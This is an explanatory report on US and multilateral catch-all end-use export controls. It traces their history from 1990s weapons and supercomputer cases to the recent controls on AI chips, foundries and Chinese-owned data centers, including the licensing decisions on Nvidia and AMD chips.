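# Catch-all end-use export controls on AI chips and supercomputers

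## What is a catch-all export control, and where did it come from?

A catch-all export control requires a license for goods that are on no control list, or that an exporter could otherwise ship without one. It applies when the exporter knows that the goods are going to a forbidden use, or when the government tells the exporter that they are. Governments created these controls in the 1980s and 1990s to keep goods out of programs to build nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the missiles that carry them. The United States has since extended the controls to supercomputers, to AI chips and the factories that make them and, from November 2026, to data centers that rent computing power to Chinese-owned companies.

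Most export controls start from a list. A government writes down the technical features that make an item sensitive, and an exporter compares its product with the entries. In the United States, the main list for dual-use goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses, is the Commerce Control List. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers it as part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Whether a list-based control applies depends on what the item is and where it is going, so an exporter can usually work it out from a data sheet and an address.

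Over 95 percent of US exports fall under the EAR but do not appear on its control list, according to *"Catch All" Controls* (Nilsson, 2000), a talk by a senior policy analyst at the Commerce Department. Catch-all controls exist mainly for these goods. One of the talk's examples of a warning sign is an order for a high-performance computer from a small bakery. The seller might be free to ship the same computer to a university in the same town. The seller should worry about the mismatch between the computer and the buyer, which a technical threshold cannot capture.

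Buyers can avoid a list-based control by choosing products just below its limits. A catch-all control has no such limits, but the seller has to judge a stranger's intentions, and the government may never hear of a sale that the seller misjudged.

### From nuclear end uses to a general rule

According to Nilsson, the US had one of the broadest export control systems in the world by the 1970s, but officials still could not stop weapons programs from buying ordinary goods that needed no license. In the early 1980s, they introduced the first catch-all controls, on items headed for nuclear end uses. These covered anything directly or indirectly related to making nuclear weapons, reactors and fuels.

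The end of the Cold War then shrank the lists. The Commerce Department processed 175,000 individual licenses in 1980 but fewer than 13,000 in 1999. Before and during the Gulf War of 1991, US officials discovered that Iraq had used unlisted, low-level dual-use items to make chemical and biological weapons and missiles. Nilsson presents the new catch-all rules as a way to offset decontrol, with the government listing fewer goods and making sellers responsible for where unlisted goods went.

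Those rules were part of the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, which the White House press secretary, Fitzwater (1990), announced on December 13, 1990. The initiative placed worldwide controls on a list of 50 chemicals. Its catch-all part required licenses for exports that might contribute to missiles or to chemical and biological weapons; such a requirement already existed for nuclear weapons. The initiative also set penalties for US citizens who knowingly helped such programs. Fitzwater also announced that President George H. W. Bush had decided several long-pending applications to sell high-performance computers to Brazil, India and China, approving some on condition of strict safeguards to keep the machines in civilian use. Powerful computers were already a proliferation concern, but officials still handled them as individual license cases.

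The White House (1991) followed with the regulations on March 7, 1991, citing Saddam Hussein's chemical attacks and Scud missiles. The regulations controlled the activities of US exporters and citizens who "know or are informed" that their efforts would assist a foreign weapons program. US officials conceded that the United States could not do this alone, and began pressing allies to adopt similar controls through the export control regimes. These regimes are informal groups of supplier countries that agree on common lists and guidelines, which each member puts into its own law.

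Countries adopted catch-all controls in national law well before the multilateral regimes added them to their guidelines. The European Union introduced a catch-all across its member states in 1994. By 1997, a substantial majority of the members of the nonproliferation regimes had catch-all controls, according to the annual report of the Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called. The Australia Group, the regime for chemical and biological weapons, did not add one to its guidelines until June 2002. Anthony (2003), in *Supply-side measures*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, identified this as the first catch-all adopted by any multilateral regime, and doubted that it would have happened if the provision had not already been part of EU law. Most of the group's members already had the necessary legal powers, but the guidelines set a common minimum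 and provided a text that countries outside the group could copy.

The Wassenaar Arrangement followed in 2003. It covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, and it replaced CoCom, the Cold War body through which Western allies restricted trade with the Soviet bloc.

### Who has to do what, and when

Paragraph 7 of the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) sets out two duties for exporters of unlisted items. If the authorities inform an exporter that the items "may be intended" for chemical or biological weapons activities, the exporter needs an authorization. If the exporter is itself aware that the items are intended to contribute to such activities, it must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require an authorization. The authorities can therefore act on a possibility, while the exporter has to act on its own only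 when it is aware of the intended use.

Wassenaar members copied this structure but changed the test. Under the 2003 statement on non-listed items, which appears in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Compendium of Best Practice Documents* (2018), the control covers exports for "military end-use", and only to destinations under a United Nations arms embargo or a regional embargo that the exporting state observes. The restriction by destination makes sense. Chemical and biological weapons are illegal under treaties, so helping to make them is wrong anywhere, but most countries may lawfully buy tanks and radars, so refusing an export for military use requires a further reason, which the embargo provides.

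It is harder to say what "military" covers, because each Wassenaar member defines the term for itself. A footnote describes it as use in conjunction with an item on that member's own military list, but this is only a guide, and a member could define the term differently and still comply. Under the footnote's description, a computer that runs a missile battery would count, but one that runs an army's payroll probably would not.

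The American version requires more of the exporter. Nilsson described three features: a rule about what the exporter knows, a process for informing exporters, and limits on what US persons may do. Under the first, an exporter who knows of a weapons end use must apply for a license, rather than notify officials and wait for them to decide whether it needs one. Section 744.2 of the EAR, in *Title 15* of the Code of Federal Regulations, applies this rule to any item under US jurisdiction that will go "directly or indirectly" into specified nuclear activities, in every country except a few that are exempt. Under the third, US persons may not knowingly support a weapons program, even without supplying goods, and may not ship an item to one even if the item has no connection with the United States.

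When the rules first came in, companies objected that they had no idea which buyers worried the government. Officials from several agencies therefore began reviewing cases and telling exporters when a proposed sale posed an unacceptable risk of diversion, meaning the movement of an item to a user, place or use that the rules forbid without a license. They could notify a single company by letter or publish the buyer's name in the Federal Register, the government's daily record of rule changes. BIS now keeps such names on its Entity List.

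Nilsson called the "is informed" process essentially a subset of the knowledge rule, and said in 2000 that the regulations did not codify it. The regulations do, however, require exporters to obtain a license once the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has individually informed them about a transaction. BIS's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses* referred exporters to Part 744 of the EAR, which contains the end-use and end-user controls, for this duty. An "is informed" letter also ends any argument about what the seller knew. Because a letter needs no new published rule, BIS can act quickly and against a single company, as it did in 2022 with letters to the chip designers Nvidia and AMD.

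### What counts as knowing

Without a letter, whether the control applies depends on "knowledge", which the EAR define more broadly than ordinary speech does. The Bureau of Industry and Security's current definition includes both "positive knowledge that the circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur" and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Officials may infer that awareness from a person's "conscious disregard of facts" known to that person or "willful avoidance of facts". The variants "know", "reason to know" and "reason to believe" have the same meaning.

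So an exporter can "know" something it has never confirmed. The definition still concerns a particular seller's state of mind, so it is narrower than a negligence rule. According to NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University blog on corporate law, the "high probability" standard has been in the EAR since 1996 and in the main US law against foreign bribery since 1988. In 2004 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed replacing the words "high probability" and adding a "reasonable person" test, under which a careless exporter could have had knowledge of something it had never considered. The current definition keeps "high probability" and has no "reasonable person" test.

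The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS's "Know Your Customer" Guidance and Red Flags* explains how an exporter should behave under this standard. If nothing in the information that reaches a firm looks odd, the firm may take the customer's word and has no duty to investigate. The duty arises when there is a red flag, which is any abnormal circumstance suggesting an improper use, user or destination. For example, a customer might offer cash for a very expensive machine that buyers normally finance, turn down routine installation, or give a freight forwarder as the final address. Another listed example is a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. BIS has since added red flags about supercomputers and advanced chips.

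When a red flag comes up, the firm has to ask about the end use, the end user and the destination, and then reassess all the information it has. It can go ahead with the sale if the answers explain the red flag. Otherwise, it should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS, usually in a license application. A firm that ships anyway risks having its unresolved suspicion count as knowledge. Telling sales staff not to ask questions doesn't protect the firm either. BIS calls this self-blinding and usually treats it as an aggravating factor. What one employee knows can also count as the company's knowledge, so a suspicion can create legal problems for the company even if sales staff never report it to management.

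The weak point of a catch-all control is that it depends on what the seller knows or has reason to suspect. A competent front company shows no red flags, and an honest seller who sees none has complied with the law even if the goods end up in a weapons laboratory.

### Supercomputers in the 1990s

These controls were harder to apply to computers than to chemicals, because fast computers are useful to almost everybody. In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers and set speed limits in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The third tier had 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, civilian buyers in those countries could get machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a license, while potential military end uses required a license from 2,000 MTOPS.

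Between those two figures, whether a computer needed a license depended on its end user. A 5,000-MTOPS machine could go to a Russian oil company without a license but needed one to go to a Russian missile institute, and the exporter had to tell them apart. GAO's *Export Controls* recorded that the number of computer export licenses fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, while companies took over screening that the government had previously done. GAO thought this screening was particularly difficult in China, where civilian and military users could be hard to distinguish.

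Catch-all controls ran into problems almost immediately in Russia. The best-documented case involves IBM's Moscow subsidiary and Arzamas-16, a nuclear weapons laboratory. The USIS Washington File's *IBM Unit Fined $8.5 Million for Computer Exports to Russia* (1998) includes the Justice Department's account. The subsidiary began negotiating with the laboratory in early 1995, knowing that it researched nuclear explosives. In February 1996 IBM applied, as the rules required, for a US license to sell the laboratory one computer. IBM planned to ship the computer from Germany, so it also needed a German license, which the German government refused in May.

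That same month the subsidiary began separate talks with Ofort, an affiliate of the laboratory's purchasing agent, about a network of computers. It arranged for laboratory employees to see such a network in operation at a government site in Japan. In September it sold Ofort sixteen computers and two high-speed switches for about $1.5 million. They reached the laboratory by truck from the Netherlands in early October, shortly before the Commerce Department told IBM that it would not grant the original license at that time. In November an IBM employee helped install the sixteen machines, and Ofort ordered another for about $600,000. IBM did not apply for a license for either sale.

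The subsidiary told its own headquarters that the machines were for oil field research, according to court papers cited in Miller's *IBM Unit Admits It Made Illegal Sales* (1998). It pleaded guilty in July 1998 to 17 counts, admitting that it had "reason to believe" the computers would be used for nuclear weapons work. The judge imposed the maximum criminal fine of $8.5 million, roughly four times the value of the goods. The Bureau of Export Administration's *IBM East Europe/Asia Ltd. Fined $8.5 Million for Illegal Exports* (1998) also reports a civil penalty of $171,000 and a two-year denial of export privileges, which the agency suspended.

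Silicon Graphics, a California computer maker, sold four systems to another weapons laboratory, Chelyabinsk-70, in 1996. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the company later pleaded guilty to two felony charges and agreed to pay $1 million in criminal fines. A civil penalty of $182,000 also covered illegal computer exports to Israel and failures to report sales elsewhere.

Neither laboratory was obscure, and IBM had already named Arzamas-16 in a license application. A Commerce Department spokesperson told Arms Control Today that checking a government list of banned buyers was not enough: "The law requires the exporter to know the customer." These cases therefore support using the knowledge standard to punish exporters, but they are much less encouraging about its ability to prevent such sales. Russia declined to return the IBM machines. Arms Control Today's *U.S. HPCs to Be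 Moved to Russian Civilian Center* reports that the two governments settled the matter only in 1999, when they agreed to move sixteen of the machines to a civilian computing center.

Congress responded to the Russian sales, and to an unlicensed sale to a military user in China, by leaving less to exporters' judgment. It required companies to notify the Commerce Department before exporting high-performance computers to countries of concern, according to GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*.

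The speed limits had a deeper problem, which better compliance by exporters could not have fixed. Ordinary computers kept getting faster, so any fixed limit soon covered machines on general sale. Buyers could also link many slower machines into one fast system. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the control system ineffective because it applied to individual machines and could not prevent a country from clustering uncontrolled ones. The network of sixteen computers at Arzamas-16 had already shown how useful linked machines could be to a weapons laboratory.

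The government kept raising the limit. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) raised it to 85,000 MTOPS for third-tier countries and ended the advance notices that Congress had demanded. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), the president announced an increase to 190,000 MTOPS a year later. That was 27 times the civilian limit of 1996. Officials justified the changes mainly by how widely such computers were available, because they had little else to go by. GAO had found in 1998 that, except for nuclear weapons, they had never worked out which countries could use which speeds for which military purposes.

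The catch-all remained in force through these changes because it did not depend on speed. A computer far below the limit still needed a license if the seller knew it would be used in a nuclear, chemical, biological or missile program. As the thresholds rose, this rule alone covered a growing share of the trade.

### What the doctrine takes for granted

Catch-all controls rest on four assumptions about the trade they govern, and the weapons cases satisfied them unevenly.

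The forbidden use has to be specific. A seller who learns that a buyer is designing a nuclear explosive, for example, knows that this use is forbidden. "Military end-use" is vaguer, as Wassenaar's members acknowledged when they left each government to define it.

A catch-all control is workable only when there are few suspect users, because officials can write letters about a few dozen laboratories and procurement agents but not about a whole economy in which any firm might supply the military. The Office of Technology Assessment (1994), then Congress's research arm on technical matters, described catch-alls for chemical and biological weapons that applied only to certain listed countries, and one for missiles that relied partly on a list of named programs.

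The seller has to be able to find out how the product will be used. IBM's subsidiary could, because the customer's staff came to inspect the product and an IBM employee went to install it. A manufacturer of pumps or valves that sells through distributors learns much less about this. Anthony asked how much the makers of civilian products could reasonably be expected to know about weapons programs in the countries where they did business, and doubted that every government had the technical understanding to advise them.

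For a catch-all to work, other suppliers have to cooperate. Germany's refusal in the IBM case shows that cooperation can help, but the later shipment through the Netherlands shows that one country's refusal may not be enough. The regimes are weakest on this kind of cooperation. Australia Group members promise to consult before they approve a sale essentially identical to one that another member has refused, but the promise does not cover refusals under a catch-all, so one member can fill a suspicious order for unlisted equipment that another has turned down without the two ever consulting. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015), one member's refusal to sell even a listed item does not oblige other members to refuse.

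A control can be worth having even when some of these conditions are not met. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that partial enforcement still forces a buyer to find an unscrupulous seller, make do with small quantities and perhaps go without spare parts and technical service. It thought export controls had their best chance of working against nuclear programs, because fissile material is difficult and costly to make. It thought they were unlikely to be a strong barrier to biological weapons, because commercial food processors and the pharmaceutical industry already used the basic equipment.

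## How did the United States extend end-use controls to supercomputers and AI chips?

The catch-all rules of the 1990s relied on sellers to notice when an ordinary-looking order was for a weapons program. For Chinese supercomputers, BIS first added organizations it already suspected to the Entity List. It then wrote to the two American companies that designed the fastest AI chips. In October 2022, it made building any sufficiently powerful computer in China a controlled end use, whatever the computer was for.

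### Naming the users

In February 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added China's National University of Defense Technology and the national supercomputing centers in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin to its Entity List. According to BIS (2022), the university had used American processors and boards to build two machines, TianHe-1A and TianHe-2, and US officials believed that the machines served "nuclear explosive activities". Section 744.2, the old nuclear catch-all, forbids that use.

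BIS added five more organizations in June 2019, including the server maker Sugon and the chip designer Higon. It cited their military ties and their work on exascale computers, which perform at least a billion billion calculations a second. In April 2021 it added seven more, including the chip developer Phytium and four supercomputing centers, citing their support for China's military actors, "destabilizing military modernization" and weapons programs. BIS's reasons had widened from nuclear explosives to the armed forces in general.

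A listing spares the exporter most of the judgment that a catch-all requires. If the buyer is on the list, the exporter needs a license for anything under US jurisdiction, even a computer that will only forecast the weather. But the control covers only listed organizations, so a new laboratory with the same purpose can buy freely until officials discover it. Officials also need specific facts about each organization before they can list it. TianHe-2 had been ranked the world's fastest supercomputer for more than a year and a half before BIS listed the university that built it.

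### The letters of August 2022

On August 26, 2022, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell its A100 chip and the forthcoming H100 to China or Russia. AMD received a similar notice affecting its MI250. According to an Nvidia filing quoted by Fox News, the requirement addressed the risk that the chips would be used in, or diverted to, a "military end use" or used by a "military end user". Nvidia told investors that about $400 million of expected sales that quarter were at risk. AMD expected no material effect.

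The letters took effect immediately, six weeks before BIS published a rule. Speed matters because buyers can stockpile chips. But a letter binds only the company that receives it, so a third designer with an equally fast chip could have kept selling. This gap was small in 2022 because Nvidia and AMD made nearly all of these chips, but it would be much larger in a market with dozens of suppliers.

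Companies also had no chance to comment on the letters beforehand. Within a week the government had to authorize exports that Nvidia needed to finish developing the H100, a problem that consultation might have exposed earlier. Published rules, though, have given companies little more opportunity to comment in advance. The October 2022 rule began to take effect on the day BIS released it, with comments due in December, and US export control law exempts such rules from the usual requirement of advance notice. Unlike a rule, a letter has no public text. Outsiders learned of these letters because Nvidia and AMD disclosed them to shareholders.

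The letters also cited a military risk to restrict sales to every customer in China, including those with no known military connection. In practice, they worked like a short control list.

### Two controls in one rule

The October 2022 rule put that list into the regulations. It created entry 3A090 on the Commerce Control List for advanced chips, and a companion entry, 4A090, for computers that contain them. The original 3A090 covered chips that combined high computing speed with fast connections to other chips. Exporters needed a license to ship them to China regardless of how the customer planned to use them, and BIS would presume denial for most applications. Many accounts of the "AI chip controls" are mainly about 3A090, which is an ordinary list-based control rather than a catch-all.

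The end-use control is in a separate section, § 744.23, and depends on what the exporter knows about where the goods are going. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected 1,600 additional license applications a year from the new list entries and only five from § 744.23, which suggests that BIS saw the end-use control as a backstop.

Section 744.23 first applied only to China. It now covers Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5), which include China. The table follows the February 2025 text in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*. "Advanced" chips here are, roughly, processors of the 16/14-nanometer generation or newer and the densest memory chips.

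| What the exporter knows about the item | What needs a license |
|---|---|
| It is for a supercomputer in one of these places | Chips and computers under specified list entries |
| It is for making chips at a factory there that produces advanced ones | Any item subject to the EAR |
| It is for making chips at a factory there, but the exporter does not know whether the factory produces advanced ones | Chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology on the control list |
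| It is for designing advanced chips that a factory there will produce | Chip-design software and technology |
| It is for making chipmaking equipment there | Any item on the control list |

Only the factory provision is a full catch-all. It requires a license even for unlisted items, such as a pump or a cleaning fluid, if the seller knows that they will help make chips at an advanced plant. Packaging and testing do not count as production unless they change the chip's technology level.

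The supercomputer provision is narrower. It covers chips and computers under certain entries, including some, such as 3A991, whose items normally need no license for China. It does not cover a supercomputer's racks or cooling system, or chips under 3A090, which need a license anyway. In practice, it therefore affects weaker chips that someone plans to buy in bulk. It also covers maintenance and repair, so a replacement processor for an existing machine can need a license.

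The rule in the third row of the table departs from the knowledge standard. If an exporter of chipmaking equipment or one of the other specified items cannot find out how advanced a factory is, it has to apply for a license even without a red flag.

The rule also extended US jurisdiction to some goods made abroad, including supercomputer parts, if their makers used specified American technology or software. BIS explained that manufacturers outside the United States made many of the parts, so controlling only shipments from the United States would not have covered them. For the same reason, it tightened the restrictions on 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List.

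### When is a computer a supercomputer?

The October 2022 rule defines a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision, or 200 petaflops at 32-bit precision, within a volume of 41,600 cubic feet or less. A petaflop is a million billion calculations a second, and the precision is the number of binary digits used to store each number. A hall about 65 feet square with a ten-foot ceiling has roughly that volume.

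Nvidia rates its H200, a 2024 chip, at 34 teraflops (0.034 petaflops) for ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, so reaching the 100-petaflop threshold takes about 2,940 chips. The chip's specialized matrix units reach 67 teraflops, and at that speed about 1,490 chips are enough. Those 1,490 chips fit into fewer than 200 eight-chip servers, which would fill only a small part of the hall. Large AI companies buy tens of thousands of chips.

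Unlike the 1990s limits on computer speed, the definition of a supercomputer counts the capacity of the whole system, including linked machines. A buyer could still spread the chips across several buildings, and an exporter who supplies a few hundred may not know how many the customer already owns.

The larger objection is that the definition of a supercomputer ignores what the machine is for. Section 744.23 is an end-use control in form, but the "use" is the existence of a computer with a certain amount of computing power. It therefore forbids a 100-petaflop computer that models the climate but not a 90-petaflop one that designs warheads, although the old nuclear catch-all would still cover the second. The way it measures computing power also suits weapons simulation better than AI, because physicists often need 64-bit arithmetic, whereas AI developers mostly train models at 16 bits or fewer.

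The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued that China's policy of military-civil fusion, which removes barriers between civilian research and the defense industry, "makes it more difficult to tell which items are made for restricted end uses". BIS was writing about Americans who help Chinese chip factories, but the argument applies at least as well to computers. A supercomputing center can run both climate models and missile simulations without the seller knowing. Sellers who can't tell what a supercomputer will be used for can at least ask how large it will be.

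That is a good reason to stop using purpose as a test, but a weaker reason to think that any given Chinese supercomputer serves the military. The evidence BIS cited for actual weapons work concerned particular organizations, nearly all of which it had already listed. The rule extended the suspicion from those organizations to the whole country. The seller's knowledge of a "use" adds little to a rule that broad, which makes it closer to an embargo on a level of computing power than to an end-use control.

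### The 2023 and 2024 updates

Nvidia responded to the 2022 rule with the A800 and H800, versions of its chips for China with slower connections between chips. Because the list entry required both high speed and fast connections, these fell outside it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), published that October, closed the gap by dropping the connection speed and relying on total processing performance, or TPP:

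TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of trillions of multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform per second. The factor of 2 reflects that engineers count each step as two operations. Multiplying by bit length keeps a chip from scoring higher just because it does more calculations at lower precision. The H200 can perform about 495 trillion steps per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or roughly 15,800. The main threshold was 4,800. Lower thresholds applied to chips with a high "performance density", which is TPP divided by chip area, so that buyers could not simply use more small chips.

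The 2023 rule also extended the list controls to more countries. It required a license for advanced chips going to a company that was headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent was, even if the chips were going to the company's data center elsewhere. A companion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), revised the controls on chipmaking equipment.

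In April 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) corrected mistakes in the earlier rules, including a wrong cross-reference on replacement parts, and clarified other provisions. BIS made a much larger change in December, when it extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to AI chips.

### The H20 letter

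Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of about 2,370, just below the new 2,400 threshold. It also had fast memory, which helps a chip run trained AI models but which TPP doesn't measure.

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20, or any other chip that matched its memory or connection speeds, to China. According to Nvidia's disclosure to investors, the government's concern was that the chips might go into "a supercomputer in China". The stated risk had previously been military end use. A few thousand H20s would reach the 32-bit threshold in § 744.23's definition of a supercomputer, which made the new case easy to state. Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments, and recorded $4.5 billion. AMD, whose MI308 faced the same requirement, warned of charges of about $800 million.

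BIS used a letter to restrict the H20, a chip designed to pass its published limits, without rewriting those limits. Three months later, in July, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the chip. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the decision followed a White House meeting between President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. According to the Congressional Research Service, some former officials objected to what they saw as trading national security decisions for trade concessions or government revenue. Officials can drop a requirement imposed by private letter almost as easily as they can impose it, and outsiders have no text against which to judge the change.

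### Chinese companies outside China

BIS first placed the 2023 ownership test in § 744.23, among the end-use controls. In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, moved the part that covers the most powerful chips to § 742.6, among the list-based controls. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule's new requirements. Exporters could reasonably wonder whether the older ownership requirement still applied.

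The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, explained that the promise not to enforce the Diffusion Rule's new requirements did not apply to the ownership test, because the test predated that rule. A Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company had therefore needed a license for advanced chips all along. In June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that the guidance also applied to computers and other products that contain the chips.

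This reading of the legal history is persuasive, but it is less clear that everyone had followed it. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, described concern that Chinese AI companies had bought Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. Officials disagreed over whether their policy had opened a gap, according to Bloomberg reporting summarized in Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). The guidance also allowed legitimate data center operators to keep using chips they already had, until further notice. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, read this as covering chips that had arrived without a valid license, so chips exported during the confusion could stay in use.

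In November 2026, BIS restored other license requirements that predated the Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### Licenses for China since December 2025

While BIS was defending the ownership test, it was also licensing powerful chips for export to China itself. On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200 and similar chips, with 25 percent going to the US government, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on January 15. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, one of the two chips that BIS gave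 as examples, has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS evidently set the TPP limit to fit that chip.

The license requirement remained, and the conditions are demanding on paper. A laboratory in the United States has to test samples from each shipment. Exports of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers, and the Chinese buyer has to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The exporter also has to certify that the end-use and end-user controls do not forbid the sale. Sales to Chinese companies' data centers abroad still face a presumption of denial, so a Chinese company can have a better chance of getting an H200 for a data center in China than for one abroad.

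This policy fits badly with the 2022 argument that military-civil fusion makes it hard to tell Chinese buyers' civilian and military purposes apart. If so, it is difficult to see how a certificate and customer screening can separate them. A congressional committee highlighted four Chinese companies among the approved buyers (Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD), and all four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

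That headline figure comes from licensing records that the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on November 19. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China and BIS approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. The records are older than the news coverage suggests. The tables date from May 11 and list the approved transactions as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). They also split the 150,000 chips that Reuters reported for Tencent into 75,000 from Nvidia and 75,000 from AMD, the latter through a subsidiary. An approval for 75,000 H200s covers enough chips for at least 25 supercomputers under the legal definition.

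Actual deliveries were far smaller. In February, a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). By May, the department had cleared around ten Chinese buyers, but none had received a delivery (Shepardson and Freifeld, Reuters). In July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told lawmakers that shipments had begun and called the quantity "trivial", but did not publish a figure (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

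American licensing was only one obstacle to shipments. In August, China was admitting limited deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent under its own case-by-case import licenses (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). By mid-November, Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China even where it had US approval (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). The low shipments are therefore poor evidence that BIS was strict.

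## How do the rules reach made-to-order chips and rented computing power?

A Chinese company can get advanced computing power without buying a finished AI chip. It can design its own chip and pay a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, to produce it, or it can rent time on chips in a data center abroad. These suppliers usually know less than the seller of a finished chip does. A foundry may be unable to tell how fast a chip will be once another firm has packaged it, and a data center operator may not know what its customers' programs do. BIS has responded by relying less on what suppliers know about a customer's purpose and more on facts they can count or look up.

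### The TSMC chips in Huawei's processor

Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019. Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest foundry, uses American technology in its factories, so its chips fall under US rules. It needs a US license to make chips for Huawei or to make certain advanced chips for any customer in China. TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since September 2020.

Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, was not on the Entity List when it ordered an AI chip from TSMC. In the fall of 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor, and found TSMC silicon inside. The silicon matched the chip Sophgo had ordered, according to *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo, and in November BIS ordered TSMC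 by letter to stop sending China chips suitable for AI that were of the 7-nanometer generation or newer. BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025.

Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million chips of this design and that they had probably ended up with Huawei. Sources told Reuters in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, because the regulations allow a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal sales. A $1 billion maximum would imply sales of about $500 million, or roughly $170 a chip on Heim's count. Fines can be much lower than the maximum. Seagate paid $300 million in 2023 for shipping over $1.1 billion of hard drives to Huawei. BIS had taken no public action against TSMC at the time of the Reuters report, and it does not appear to have announced a penalty since.

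Whether TSMC broke the rules depends on the chip's performance and, for the link to Huawei, on what TSMC knew or had reason to suspect. Heim argued that TSMC should not have made such an AI design for any company headquartered in China, especially given the risk that Huawei would get it. A foundry could reply that it makes thousands of designs and has little more than the customer's word about most of them. BIS took that problem seriously and responded by no longer accepting the customer's word.

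### Restricted until shown otherwise

BIS's foundry rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025), explains why a foundry can struggle to check a customer's claims. Its contract may forbid it to analyze the design file, and even if analysis is allowed, it may find the chip's performance hard to judge. A customer can also order a modest chip and have another company package it into a product that exceeds the limits.

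BIS had already given foundries a red flag in 2023 for products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. (Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors.) That threshold was too high, since BIS later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could still exceed the limits in 3A090, the control list entry for advanced chips. The red flag did not cover a 45-billion-transistor chip, for example, even if it exceeded those limits.

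The 2025 rule shifts the burden of proof to the foundry. BIS presumes that any logic chip of roughly the 16/14-nanometer generation or newer falls under 3A090 and is meant for data centers. The foundry needs a license unless it can rebut that presumption.

The simplest way is to have a trusted designer. BIS keeps a list of approved designers, which have applied and passed a review by a committee of officials. It also recognizes "authorized" designers, which must be headquartered in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries and have no parent company in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. They must agree to give the foundry information about their orders, which it passes to BIS. Since April 13, 2026, they must also have applied for approval, and they lose authorized status 180 days after applying.

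A chip from any other designer could escape the presumption if the finished product had fewer than 30 billion transistors. Either the foundry had to package the chip itself, outside China and the other embargoed countries, and confirm the count, or a packaging company on a separate BIS list had to confirm it. For products without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*. The increase presumably allows for ordinary processors, which also gain transistors with each generation.

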